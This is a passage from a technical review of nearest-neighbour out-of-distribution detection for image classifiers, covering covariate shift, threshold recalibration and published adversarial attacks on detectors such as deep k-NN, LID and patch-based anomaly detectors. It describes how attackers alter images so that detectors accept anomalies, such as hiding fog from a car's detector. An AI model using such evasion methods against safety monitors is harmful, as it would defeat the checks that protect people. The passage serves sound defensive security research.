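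Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector is not a good guide to whether a classifier will perform well. This seems right for comparisons between datasets. But among the measured images from a similar angle, accuracy was 10 to 24 percentage points lower on the flagged images than on the accepted ones, so distance gave some information about accuracy. The results for the steeper angle are less reliable because there were only 114 images, and each network accepted between 5 and 21 of them.

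### Small and large shifts

Sometimes an operator wants to detect covariate shift itself. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) treat shifted images as the ones to detect. They tested neighbour distance on features from a ViT-B/16 and measured the distance between each dataset's average features and ImageNet's. Their test included GenImage, a set of computer-generated pictures of ImageNet classes.

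| | Neighbour distance, AUROC | Cosine distance, middle layer | Cosine distance, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.3% | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| GenImage | 59.5% | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet-C | 75.0% | 0.065–0.074 | 0.215–0.383 |
| ImageNet-R | 86.0% | 0.037 | 0.344 |

Neighbour distance detected large shifts fairly well but was close to chance on the two small ones. None of the other 13 detectors in the same group did much better on these. DisCoPatch, which is trained on both ordinary and shifted images, reached 90.6% on ImageNet-V2 and 92.9% on GenImage, but only 72.0% on ImageNet-R.

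The choice of layer could matter as much as the choice of detector. In the middle layer, corrupted images are farther from ImageNet than restyled images are, but in the final layer this is true only of the strongest corruptions. Neighbour distance normally uses features from the end of the network, which may be why it detects restyled images more easily than corrupted ones. Gabetni and colleagues found that the middle layers separated the shifts best, perhaps because later layers discard details that don't help to identify the class. An operator could therefore measure distance in late-layer features to find new classes and in middle-layer features to monitor image quality.

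A batch of images can clearly reveal a shift that is very hard to detect from one image. Suppose an operator compares the distances of 100 new images with those of 10,000 old ones. Without a shift, the expected AUROC is 50%, with a standard error of about 2.9 points, so an AUROC of 58.3% is almost three standard errors above 50%. With 1,000 new images, the same AUROC is almost nine standard errors above it. These standard errors are valid only if the images are independent, which frames from one video are not. The comparison also doesn't show whether the cause is a new camera or a group of new objects.

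### Why a fixed threshold stops working

The threshold is a quantile of ID scores from a particular period. After a shift, new ID scores come from a different distribution, so the share above the threshold is no longer what was intended. The conformal guarantee fails for the same reason, since a shift that raises r_k makes new ID inputs more likely to rank high among the calibration scores.

We can roughly estimate the false alarm rate on shifted images from the AUROCs that Gabetni and colleagues report. If the scores of ordinary and shifted images both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 75%, as for ImageNet-C, means that the shifted scores average 0.95 standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images is 1.64 standard deviations above their mean but only 0.69 above the mean of the shifted images, so it flags 24% of the shifted images. The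 same calculation gives 45% for ImageNet-R and 9% for ImageNet-V2, where the shift is barely detectable but still nearly doubles the false alarm rate.

A shift can also lower the distances, for example if a new camera produces plainer images whose features lie nearer the centre of the stored set. The detector then raises fewer false alarms, and the operator may not notice that it also misses more OOD inputs.

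### Resetting and reweighting the threshold

The simplest remedy is to recompute the threshold from recent inputs, which works if somebody has checked that those inputs are in-distribution. If the program uses all recent inputs and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, it flags 5% of them whatever they contain. When a fifth of the inputs are out-of-distribution tractors, the program misses at least three-quarters of the tractors.

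Another option is to give more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each example by w(x), the density of the new distribution at x divided by that of the old one. For a detector, the weighted p-value is

p = [w(q) + sum of w(x_i) over examples scoring at least s(q)] / [w(q) + sum of w(x_i) over all examples].

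With the correct weights, the false-alarm rate is again at most the chosen α. Suppose 900 calibration scores come from a hospital's old scanner and 100 from its new one, and the hospital now uses both equally. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the old scanner and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the new one. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted scores, which is probably good enough.

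If only one of the 1,000 calibration scores came from the new scanner, that score would have a weight of 500, and so would any query from that scanner. The calibration weights add up to 1,000, so such a query could never have a p-value below 500/1,500, or about 0.33. The guarantee would still hold, but at α = 0.05 the detector would never flag anything from the new scanner, which produces half of the images.

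The program also has to estimate the weights, usually from recent unlabelled inputs, which is difficult with hundreds of features. If those inputs include many examples of a new class, such as tractors, the estimated density of the new distribution is high around tractors, so they get large weights and become harder to flag. Reweighting corrects for covariate shift only if the new inputs contain no new classes, which is what the detector is meant to check.

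### Refreshing the stored set

Adding recent examples to the stored set reduces the larger distances. Suppose d is 4 and a shift has moved queries to a region with a hundredth of the usual density, so r_k is 3.2 times its usual value. If the operator adds recent examples equal to 1% of the stored set, and they are spread over the new region in the same way as the old examples were over the old region, the density there doubles and r_k falls to 2.7 times its usual value. Adding 10% brings it down to 1.7 times. In a region with no stored data, r_k stays large until the operator has added at least k examples there, so a detector with k = 1,000 adapts much more slowly than one with k = 10.

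A k-NN classifier needs correct labels for the new examples. A detector can store them without labels, but it should store only the kinds of input that the classifier handles properly. If an operator stores sketches of dogs because they show dogs, the alarms stop even if the classifier still labels the sketches as cats. Before storing new inputs, the operator should therefore check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of them and retrain it if necessary.

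Deleting old examples keeps the stored set small, but it can remove examples of conditions that will return. A road-scene detector that keeps only the last three months of examples will have no examples of snow when the next winter starts. Keeping some examples from every season is safer but uses more memory.

A detector that automatically updates its stored examples can come to accept anomalies as normal, even when no attacker is shifting the inputs gradually. If a cutting tool wears out slowly, each day's products are close to those of the day before, so the detector accepts and stores them all. A second detector that keeps the original examples would eventually flag the products. After a sudden but harmless change, such as new lighting, the updating detector may instead flag everything and store nothing, so somebody has to add the new examples by hand.

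Gabetni and colleagues show how sensitive automatic sorting can be to early mistakes. Their method, S-PUNA, starts with known ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture. It puts the 30 unlabelled images nearest to the ordinary ones in an ordinary set and the 30 farthest in a shifted set. It then repeatedly adds to each set the images that are clearly closer to it than to the other. It stops when the variety of the shifted set, measured from the covariance of the features, begins to fall, and then trains a small classifier on the two sets.

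When half of the mixture was shifted, S-PUNA averaged 98.2% AUROC over the four ImageNet shifts, far above neighbour distance alone. When only 5% was shifted, the average fell to 91.6%. Starting with 100 images in each set instead of 30 lowered the AUROC from 97.3% to 72.5% on ImageNet-R and from 96.3% to 50.0% on ImageNet-V2. Gabetni and colleagues attribute this drop to wrongly assigned images in the larger starting sets, which then lead the method to add more images like them. S-PUNA only separates ordinary images from different ones, so a person still has to check the different ones before any are added to the stored set.

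## Detecting adversarial examples from the labels and spacing of their neighbours

An attacker chooses a change that makes the classifier err, whereas new lighting or a new scanner changes images without regard to the classifier. If a classifier labels an altered photograph of a dog as "cat", the photograph's features in the last layers usually resemble those of cats. Its nearest stored examples in those layers are then cats, and r_k may be no larger than for a real cat.

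The alteration may still be detectable from the image's neighbours. In earlier layers, where the alteration has had less effect, the nearest stored examples may still be dogs. The distances to the neighbours may also be spaced differently than they would be for an unaltered image. Researchers built detectors based on both ideas in 2018, and others soon tested them against stronger attacks.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

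*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses the labels of an input's nearest neighbours at every layer of a trained network to choose its class. The method processes each query in five steps.

1. Run the query through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose outputs there are most similar in direction to the query's.
3. For each class j, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not j. Call this number α(q, j).
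4. Compute p_j, the share of held-out calibration examples whose own count, for their correct label, is at least α(q, j).
5. Return the class with the largest p_j. This largest value is the credibility of the answer.

The value p_j is a conformal p-value without the added 1s. Suppose a network has four layers, and an altered dog has these neighbours:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total |
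|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 140 |
| Cats | 5 | 25 | 55 | 75 | 160 |

The count against "cat" is 140 and the count against "dog" is 160. If 15 of 750 calibration examples have a count of at least 140, "cat" gets a p-value of 2%, and "dog" can't get a higher one. The program therefore outputs "cat" with a credibility of 2%, low enough to raise suspicion. Ordinary images also have neighbours with mixed labels in early layers, because those layers mostly respond to edges and colours. Calibration allows for this, since the same is true of the calibration examples.

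Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). On unaltered images, its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the network's own. They then altered images with three standard attacks that do not take the neighbours into account. FGSM changes the whole image in one step, BIM takes many small steps, and CW searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

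| Accuracy on altered images | Network alone | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, CW | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN, BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN, CW | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB, FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB, BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB, CW | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The method recovered most of the correct labels after CW attacks, probably because a minimal change moves the image barely across the classifier's boundary and leaves most of its neighbours the same. It recovered few after BIM attacks. Papernot and McDaniel suspect this is because BIM gives the image some real characteristics of the wrong class.

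Credibility is meant to catch the remaining errors. It was below 50% for most altered traffic signs, whereas softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 90% after FGSM or BIM attacks. Credibility was also low on natural OOD inputs, averaging 6% for pictures of letters shown to the digit classifier, compared with 33% for the softmax. But a 50% cut-off could reject up to half of all ordinary inputs, because credibility is a p-value. On unaltered house numbers, credibility was spread over the whole range.

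### Attacks on the vote

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the training set. The attack picks an image of another class whose first-layer output is already similar and tries to match that output. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it succeeded on 19.6% of the digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and on 70.0% of the house numbers with changes of up to 0.1. They were somewhat reassured that the successful images were ambiguous or showed the wrong digit even to a person.

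Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the method for MNIST and attacked it again. Their attacker knows the network's weights, the training set, k, the distance measure and the calibration set. The table compares their attack with the earlier one. In two rows the change to each pixel is limited, and in two the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited to roughly 3.4, the length that results from changing every pixel by 0.12.

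| | Accuracy | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 98.83% | 66.4% |
| Earlier attack, up to 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 8.1% |
| New attack, up to 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 10.4% |
| Earlier attack, length about 3.4 | 50.04% | 13.9% |
| New attack, length about 3.4 | 0.59% | 37.6% |

For the attacks, credibility is the mean over successful examples. Changes of up to 0.3 per pixel reduced the accuracy to zero. In the original test, the attacker had the same limit and the same kind of digits but succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

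The original test made the attack harder than necessary by requiring the attacker to reproduce one particular image's output at the first layer. The method only counts labels, so any mixture of neighbours with enough wrong labels is sufficient. Sitawarin and Wagner show a 6 that is misclassified as a 5 even though most of its first-layer neighbours are still 6s, because the neighbours at later layers outvote them.

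The vote is also hard to attack with the usual methods, so it can look safer than it is. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the error fastest. A count of neighbours stays constant under most tiny changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the count with a smooth approximation while searching for adversarial examples, then tested the results on the real method.

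Under the Euclidean limit, many changes affected the digit's meaning, such as removing part of the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. The changes made under the per-pixel limit were usually spread over the image and left the digit readable, so the appearance of these altered digits is less reassuring.

Rejecting every image with credibility below 10% still catches many of these adversarial examples, but it reduces accuracy on unaltered digits from 98.83% to 91.15%. It lets through 28% of the adversarial examples at a limit of 0.2 per pixel and 43% at 0.3, so the attacker gets a wrong answer accepted for roughly 23% of digits at the smaller limit and 43% at the larger. These figures probably understate the risk, because the attack wasn't designed to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless consider credibility a better warning than the softmax. They also expect a cut-off to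 reduce accuracy more on house numbers and traffic signs, where more ordinary images have low credibility.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the spacing of the neighbours and ignore their labels. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the intrinsic dimension of the data around one point. If F(r) is the probability that a random example lies within r of the query, LID is the limit of

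r F′(r) / F(r)

as r goes to zero. For data spread evenly through m dimensions, the ratio is exactly m. The program estimates LID from the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(q) = −1 / [mean of ln(r_i / r_k)],

where i runs from 1 to k.

Suppose a query lies on a line of stored examples, and its four nearest neighbours are 1, 2, 3 and 4 away. Dividing by the largest distance gives ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, whose logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their mean is −0.59, and its negative reciprocal gives an estimate of 1.7. The true value for a line is 1, but four neighbours give a poor estimate. If the query moves 3 units off the line at a right angle, the distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5, and the estimate rises to 4.2 because the distances are now proportionally closer to one another.

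Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to behave like the query off the line. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and an attacker who can alter every pixel is likely to push an image out of that part. LID can detect this when distance doesn't. In their illustration, a normal and an adversarial point have the same mean distance to their neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), but their LIDs are 1.53 and 4.36. Multiplying all the distances by ten wouldn't change either LID, because the estimate uses only the ratios between distances.

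Training the detector requires examples of attacks. For each normal training image, the program makes an adversarial version and a version with random noise of the same size. It estimates LID at every layer and trains a small classifier to separate the adversarial images from the normal and noisy ones. To save time, it looks for neighbours in a random batch of training images instead of the whole set. Ma and colleagues found that 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 could be enough.

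With ten classes, such a batch has only about ten images of each class, so the 20 neighbours must come from at least two classes. The estimate then partly measures how well separated the classes are. If a real cat image is at distance 1 from ten cats and 5 from the next ten images, its LID is 1.2. An altered dog image that has only just crossed into the cat region might be at distance 4 from ten cats and 5 from ten dogs, which gives an LID of 9.0. But if the attacker moves it far enough into the cat region that its distances match the real cat's, its LID is also 1.2.

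Ma and colleagues tested five attacks on three datasets and report that LID usually beat earlier detectors. They used the attacks' default settings, presented the detector only as a proof of concept, and left attacks of varying confidence to later work.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found it of limited use when attacks aim for different levels of confidence, and ineffective against adversarial examples made for another network. Neither failure requires the attacker to know about the detector.

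In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested LID along with eight other defences from the same conference. Their attacker has full access to the classifier and the defence, except for random choices made at test time, and must stay within the limit under which each defence was claimed to be secure. For LID on CIFAR-10, they report 5% accuracy when each pixel can change by up to 0.031 (8 steps on the usual scale of 256). Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 95% accurate on unaltered images.

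They count LID among seven defences that obscure the gradient. A standard attack on such a defence can fail because its search has gone astray, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test has this problem:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the network's internals do better than attacks with it.
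- Random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate, or unlimited changes don't bring it to 100%.

A defender can check for all of these signs without inventing a new attack. They are especially relevant to neighbour methods, where a tiny change to the query can abruptly replace one neighbour with another. However, a test that shows none of them can still be too weak.

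### Influence functions and neighbours

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, check whether the training images closest to a query are also the ones that support the network's answer. An influence function estimates how the loss on a query would change if one training image counted slightly more in training. For a training image x and a query q, it is

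−∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x),

where L is the loss, ∇ its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Training images that would lower the loss are helpful, and those that would raise it are harmful.

The most helpful training images for an unaltered image of a cat tend to be among its near neighbours in feature space, while those for an image of a dog altered to look like a cat tend to be far from its near neighbours. The program finds the most helpful and most harmful training images, records their distances from the query and their ranks among its neighbours, and trains a logistic regression on these numbers. The distances to the helpful images provide nearly all the information. On CIFAR-10 images altered by DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary, these distances alone gave an AUROC of 99.79%,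 compared with 99.82% for all the measurements together.

The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-34 networks. PGD, like BIM, is a many-step attack. The version of deep k-nearest neighbours here is Cohen and colleagues' adaptation, which trains a logistic regression on p-values from the last hidden layer. The other three detectors use all layers.

| | Deep k-NN | LID | Mahalanobis | Influence functions |
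|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 95.82% | 95.80% | 97.49% | 99.32% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 86.83% | 93.24% | 94.74% | 98.31% |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 76.71% | 51.61% | 62.05% | 77.17% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 73.78% | 73.71% | 78.53% | 96.60% |

On CIFAR-100, LID was hardly better than chance against DeepFool, even though the detector had trained on that attack and the attacker did not try to evade it. Influence functions did best in all four rows but are slow, because the program has to compare each query with every training image. To make this feasible, Cohen and colleagues compared each test image with a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

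Cohen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker knows the method and the training set but not the weights of the logistic regression. The attacker tries to cause an error while keeping the altered image's features close to those of the training images that were most helpful for the original. With features from the last hidden layer only, detection accuracy fell from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they conclude that the detector is robust to a white-box attacker.

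This evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The images that help the original prediction mostly support the correct class, so the attack pulls the features towards that class while trying to make the network choose a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they should have targeted the altered image's own neighbours, but they thought computing a gradient through the neighbour search was infeasible. Sitawarin and Wagner's smooth approximation suggests that this obstacle can be overcome. The same attack also left deep k-nearest neighbours with 90.99% and LID with 89.74%, so by that standard both would count as robust too.

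### OOD scores on images that fool the classifier

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 OOD detectors from *OpenOOD*, including neighbour distance, also catch adversarial images. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier and took no account of the detectors. In the paper's summary, none of the 16 counts as robust, and only Mahalanobis distance and its relative version count as partly robust.

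Neighbour distance could fail here because, as noted at the start, an attack that moves an image well into the wrong class also gives it near neighbours there. Mahalanobis distance does much better in Cohen and colleagues' comparison, but that version, unlike an off-the-shelf OOD score, combines distances from every layer using a logistic regression trained on adversarial examples.

Lorenz and colleagues propose testing every new OOD detector on at least a standard set of adversarial images. They put adaptive attacks at the last level of their roadmap and don't regard resistance to them as the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That seems reasonable for a detector meant to catch inputs that are unusual by accident rather than by design.

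In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) argue that the problem lies in the features. They trained a network to place each kind of MNIST digit around its own centre, then altered digits to resemble other classes. The altered digits formed clusters that overlapped with the real digits of the target class. Joe and colleagues found similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in networks protected by existing detectors, including LID.

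If an altered image of a dog has exactly the same last-layer features as a real image of a cat, no score computed from those features can tell them apart, whether it uses distances, spacing or a Gaussian. The experiment doesn't show that the overlap is always this complete. The attack on the specially trained network deliberately moved digits towards the centre of another class, which would be expected to produce some overlap. The evidence also comes from two-dimensional maps of ten-dimensional features, which can distort distances.

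Their remedy is to train the network with an extra cluster reserved for adversarial examples, so that it maps altered images away from real ones. They tested it with seven attacks, some adaptive, and report that it lowered the worst-case attack success rate by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10 compared with existing detectors. The detector is a mixture of Gaussians and stores no examples.

### Neighbours in adversarially trained features

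Defenders can also make it harder for an attacker to move the features. Adversarial training alters images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Of the six defences that Athalye and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept the highest accuracy, 47% when each pixel could change by up to 0.031.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) combined this training with neighbour search. They froze the network, took features from its third convolutional layer, and classified each query by a vote of its 75 nearest training examples. They measured accuracy on MNIST digits against an attacker who could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2.

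| | Unaltered digits | Changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | 13.63% |
| Neighbours in its features | 98.70% | 50.14% |
| Adversarially trained network | 94.70% | 75.75% |
| Neighbours in its features | 97.26% | 80.27% |
| Neighbours in raw pixels | 94.57% | 76.75% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the gain. Neighbour search adds 37 points to the ordinary network but only about 5 to the adversarially trained one, where it also improves accuracy on unaltered digits. The attacks differed with and without neighbour search, so part of each gain could come from a weaker attack. The good result for raw pixels is probably specific to MNIST, where digits are centred on a plain background and pixel distance is meaningful.

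A network trained against per-pixel changes at first seemed extremely robust to Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient attack. They suspected that its gradient was obscured, so they ran a much slower attack that uses only the final labels. On the first 100 test digits, this attack found adversarial perturbations with an average length of about 2.0, much smaller than those the gradient attack had found.

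They also offer a version with a guarantee, which doesn't depend on the choice of attack. It uses k = 1 and a network that limits how far features can move. Suppose the features never move farther than the input does. If the nearest stored example of the predicted class is at distance a and the nearest of any other class is at distance b, a change of length δ can raise a by at most δ and lower b by at most δ. The answer therefore can't change as long as

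δ < (b − a)/2.

With a = 1 and b = 3, no change shorter than 1 can alter the answer. On MNIST, the guaranteed length averaged 0.86, and it was at least 0.5 for 80% of the test digits and at least 1 for 36%. These lengths are small compared with the changes in the table, as is usual for proven guarantees.

These results all concern classification. They make it plausible that a detector would also benefit from features that are hard for an attacker to change, but an attacker who can't change the classifier's answer may still be able to make a tractor resemble a pet.

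### A detector from 2026

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, accept that adaptive attackers easily break earlier detectors, and try to compare neighbours in two spaces that an attacker can't manipulate together. One contains a network's features, and the other contains copies of the images with each pixel value rounded to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. With two decimal places, for instance, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. Their detector measures how far the neighbours' distances and labels disagree between the two spaces and passes the results to a small classifier.

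Kaul and colleagues prove bounds on these disagreements and report consistently strong results, including against adaptive attackers. Rounding to four decimal places absorbs changes of at most about 0.0018 per pixel, less than half a step on the usual 256-level scale, so most attacks also change the rounded image. The detector depends on the two spaces reacting differently, and partly on the bits staying secret. Papernot and McDaniel also reported encouraging results from their own adaptive test, but a stronger attack overturned those results a year later, so Kaul and colleagues' findings against adaptive attackers need independent testing.

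## Inputs optimised to pass a distance threshold

The attacks on deep k-nearest neighbours and LID aimed to make a classifier err. An attacker can also target an OOD detector, either altering an OOD input so that the detector accepts it or altering an ID input so that the detector rejects it. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down when its detector flags fog on the road. If an attacker alters the car's video so that the detector doesn't flag the fog, the car does not slow down.

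### How much the distance can change

Neighbour distance responds only gradually to changes in the features. Suppose an attacker moves a query's feature vector from z to z′, a distance of m = ‖z − z′‖. The k stored examples nearest to z are all within r_k(z) of it. By the triangle inequality, each of them is within r_k(z) + m of z′. At least k stored examples therefore lie within that distance of z′, so

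r_k(z′) ≤ r_k(z) + m.

The same argument with z and z′ exchanged gives r_k(z) ≤ r_k(z′) + m, and together they give

|r_k(z′) − r_k(z)| ≤ m.

So r_k changes by no more than the distance the features move. This is true for any k and any stored set, even if all k neighbours are different after the attacker's change.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and a query's r_k is 0.85. To get the query accepted, the attacker must move its features by at least 0.25, and 0.25 is enough only if they move straight towards the stored examples. With k = 1, moving 0.25 at a right angle to the nearest example's direction raises the distance to it from 0.85 to 0.89. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to a right angle, so random noise rarely brings an input below the threshold. An attacker has to find a good direction by optimisation. A larger k usually makes this harder,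 because the k nearest examples may lie in different directions.

### The encoder is the weak part

The attacker can alter only the input, and the encoder determines how far the features move in response. If the features never move more than L times as far as the input, a change δ to the input can't alter the verdict on a rejected query as long as

‖δ‖ < (r_k − τ)/L.

With the same threshold and query, an encoder that can magnify changes up to a hundredfold gives a guarantee of only 0.25/100 = 0.0025. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, changing one colour of one pixel by one level is a change of 0.0039, so the guarantee covers no possible change to such an image. An attack may need a much larger change than the guarantee, because the formula assumes that the encoder magnifies the attacker's change by the maximum amount and in the worst direction.

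Even an encoder with L = 1 would give limited protection. A 32 × 32 pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by one level produces a change of length 0.22. In a 448 × 448 pixel photograph, the same change has length 3.0, far above the guaranteed 0.25.

L matters only relative to the distances between features. Multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies L, r_k and τ by ten, so the guarantee stays the same.

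Sitawarin and Wagner measured how much several encoders of handwritten digits magnify small input changes, on average across 1,000 test images. They also attacked a 75-nearest-neighbour classifier on each encoder's features and recorded the average norm of the change needed to alter its answer.

| Features | Magnification | Change needed | Accuracy on unaltered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1 | 3.14 | 94.57% |
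| Ordinary network | 26.2 | 2.11 | 98.70% |
| Network trained to cluster each class | 37.8 | 1.71 | 99.40% |
| Autoencoder | 1.5 | 3.07 | 95.09% |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.1 | 2.09 | 96.80% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.8 | 3.04 | 97.26% |

Apart from the variational autoencoder, the encoders that magnified changes least were the hardest to attack. The variational autoencoder may be an exception because the measure of magnification ignores the scale of its features.

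The network trained to cluster each class was the most accurate and the easiest to attack. Contrastive training also pulls examples of the same class together, and it greatly improved detection of natural OOD inputs by neighbour distance. It could therefore make a detector better on ordinary benchmarks but worse against an attacker, although the clustering experiment used a different loss and tested only digit classification.

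### Why one neighbour is fragile where labels are noisy

A nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction can be much less stable than the distance r_k, because it depends on labels that may differ from one stored example to the next. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies this stability for two classes, without an encoder. The attacker knows the whole training set but can't change it. The paper defines the robustness radius at an input as the distance to the closest input that the classifier labels differently.

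They prove that, for any fixed k, this radius shrinks to zero as the stored set grows, wherever both labels are possible and the label probabilities vary smoothly. Suppose 10% of the labels in a region are wrong at random. With k = 1, each wrongly labelled example creates a small cell of wrong answers around it, and adding data brings the nearest such cell closer to any given input. Raising k to 3 makes wrong answers rarer, since at least two of the three labels must be wrong, which happens about 2.8% of the time. But a large stored set contains so many separate groups of three that one with a wrong majority is still likely to be nearby. The same argument applies to any fixed k.

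Accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness. With 10% label noise and k = 1, accuracy approaches 82%, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier, while the robustness radius approaches zero. Where the labels have no noise, the problem occurs only near the boundary between the classes.

The classifier becomes about as robust as the Bayes-optimal one if k grows at least as fast as

√(d n log n),

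where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of stored examples. With this many neighbours, the share of each label among them is close to its true probability at every possible input at once, so an attacker can't find an unlucky group. Leaving out the constants in the theorem, 50,000 examples in ten dimensions would need a k of about 2,300. In 512 dimensions they would need about 16,600, which is more than three times the number of CIFAR-10 training images in one class. Wang and colleagues don't know whether k really has to be this large, but they consider it impractical.

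They therefore suggest keeping k = 1 and pruning the stored set. Their method gives an example a "confident" label only if a large majority of its neighbours share that label. It always keeps an example if its label matches its confident label and every other example within a chosen radius r has the same confident label. It then adds back as many of the remaining examples as it can without leaving two with opposite labels within r of each other.

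For large stored sets, they prove that the pruned classifier has a robustness radius of nearly r at inputs with plenty of data around them and a clear majority label throughout the surrounding region. This improves on ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour classification, whose robustness requires the labels in that region to be unanimous.

They also tested the method on 2,000 two-dimensional points, where a confident label required at least 95% agreement among about 157 neighbours. White-box attacks reduced its accuracy less than that of ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour classification or of versions that stored adversarial examples with correct labels. The same was true for predicting the age of abalone from seven measurements. On 784-pixel images of the digits 1 and 7, with 2,000 training examples, pruning slightly reduced accuracy under small changes and improved it only under larger ones.

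These results don't imply that a detector using r_1 is equally fragile, because they concern labels, which the detector ignores. Pruning by label also wouldn't protect the detector from a tractor mislabelled as a dog if the tractor's neighbours were all dogs.

### Attacks on Mahalanobis distance in 2022

Early attacks on strong OOD detectors didn't test neighbour distance. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a large vision transformer that Google had trained on a broad set of images. The model was among the best at separating CIFAR-100 (ID) from CIFAR-10 (OOD). The attacker knew the network and the detector, and tried to make 128 OOD images look ID by changing each pixel value by at most one level (1/255).

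| AUROC | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| CLIP, comparing images with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

Only relative Mahalanobis distance stayed above chance. Averaging the scores of several networks also helped. But Fort used one simple attack with arbitrary settings, so relative Mahalanobis distance might do worse against an attack tuned to it.

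### Attacks on a stored set of patches

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked neighbour distance directly. Their detector follows AnomalyDINO and stores patches from a few flawless photographs. It scores a photograph by averaging the largest 1% of its patch distances.

The attacker knows the encoder, the stored set and the location of every defect, and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attacker tries to raise the scores of flawless products and lower those of defective ones. With four stored photographs per product, the attack reduced AUROC from 97.5% to 25.8% on MVTec-AD. Storing more photographs made little difference, as AUROC under attack was 20.8% with one photograph and 23.5% with eight.

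This attack is harsher than one a factory might face. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that altering both ID and OOD inputs in effect doubles the permitted change, because the attacker pushes the two groups of scores towards each other. Somebody trying to get a defective product through inspection would alter only that product's photograph, which would probably reduce AUROC less.

Khan and Krawczyk also built a defence that leaves the encoder unchanged. It scores several slightly shifted copies of each photograph and takes the median distance at each position. The shifts matter because DINOv2 divides a photograph into a fixed grid of patches, and a change optimised for one alignment of the grid may work less well for another. The defence includes a small additional network, trained on altered versions of the stored photographs to restore the original features before the neighbour search.

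The table gives AUROC with four stored photographs. MPDD is a benchmark of metal parts.

| | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, unaltered photographs | 97.5% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| No defence, attacked | 25.8% | 24.9% | 32.1% |
| With defence, unaltered photographs | 97.7% | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| With defence, attacker unaware of it | 76.2% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| With defence, adaptive attacker | 67.1% | 62.5% | 55.4% |

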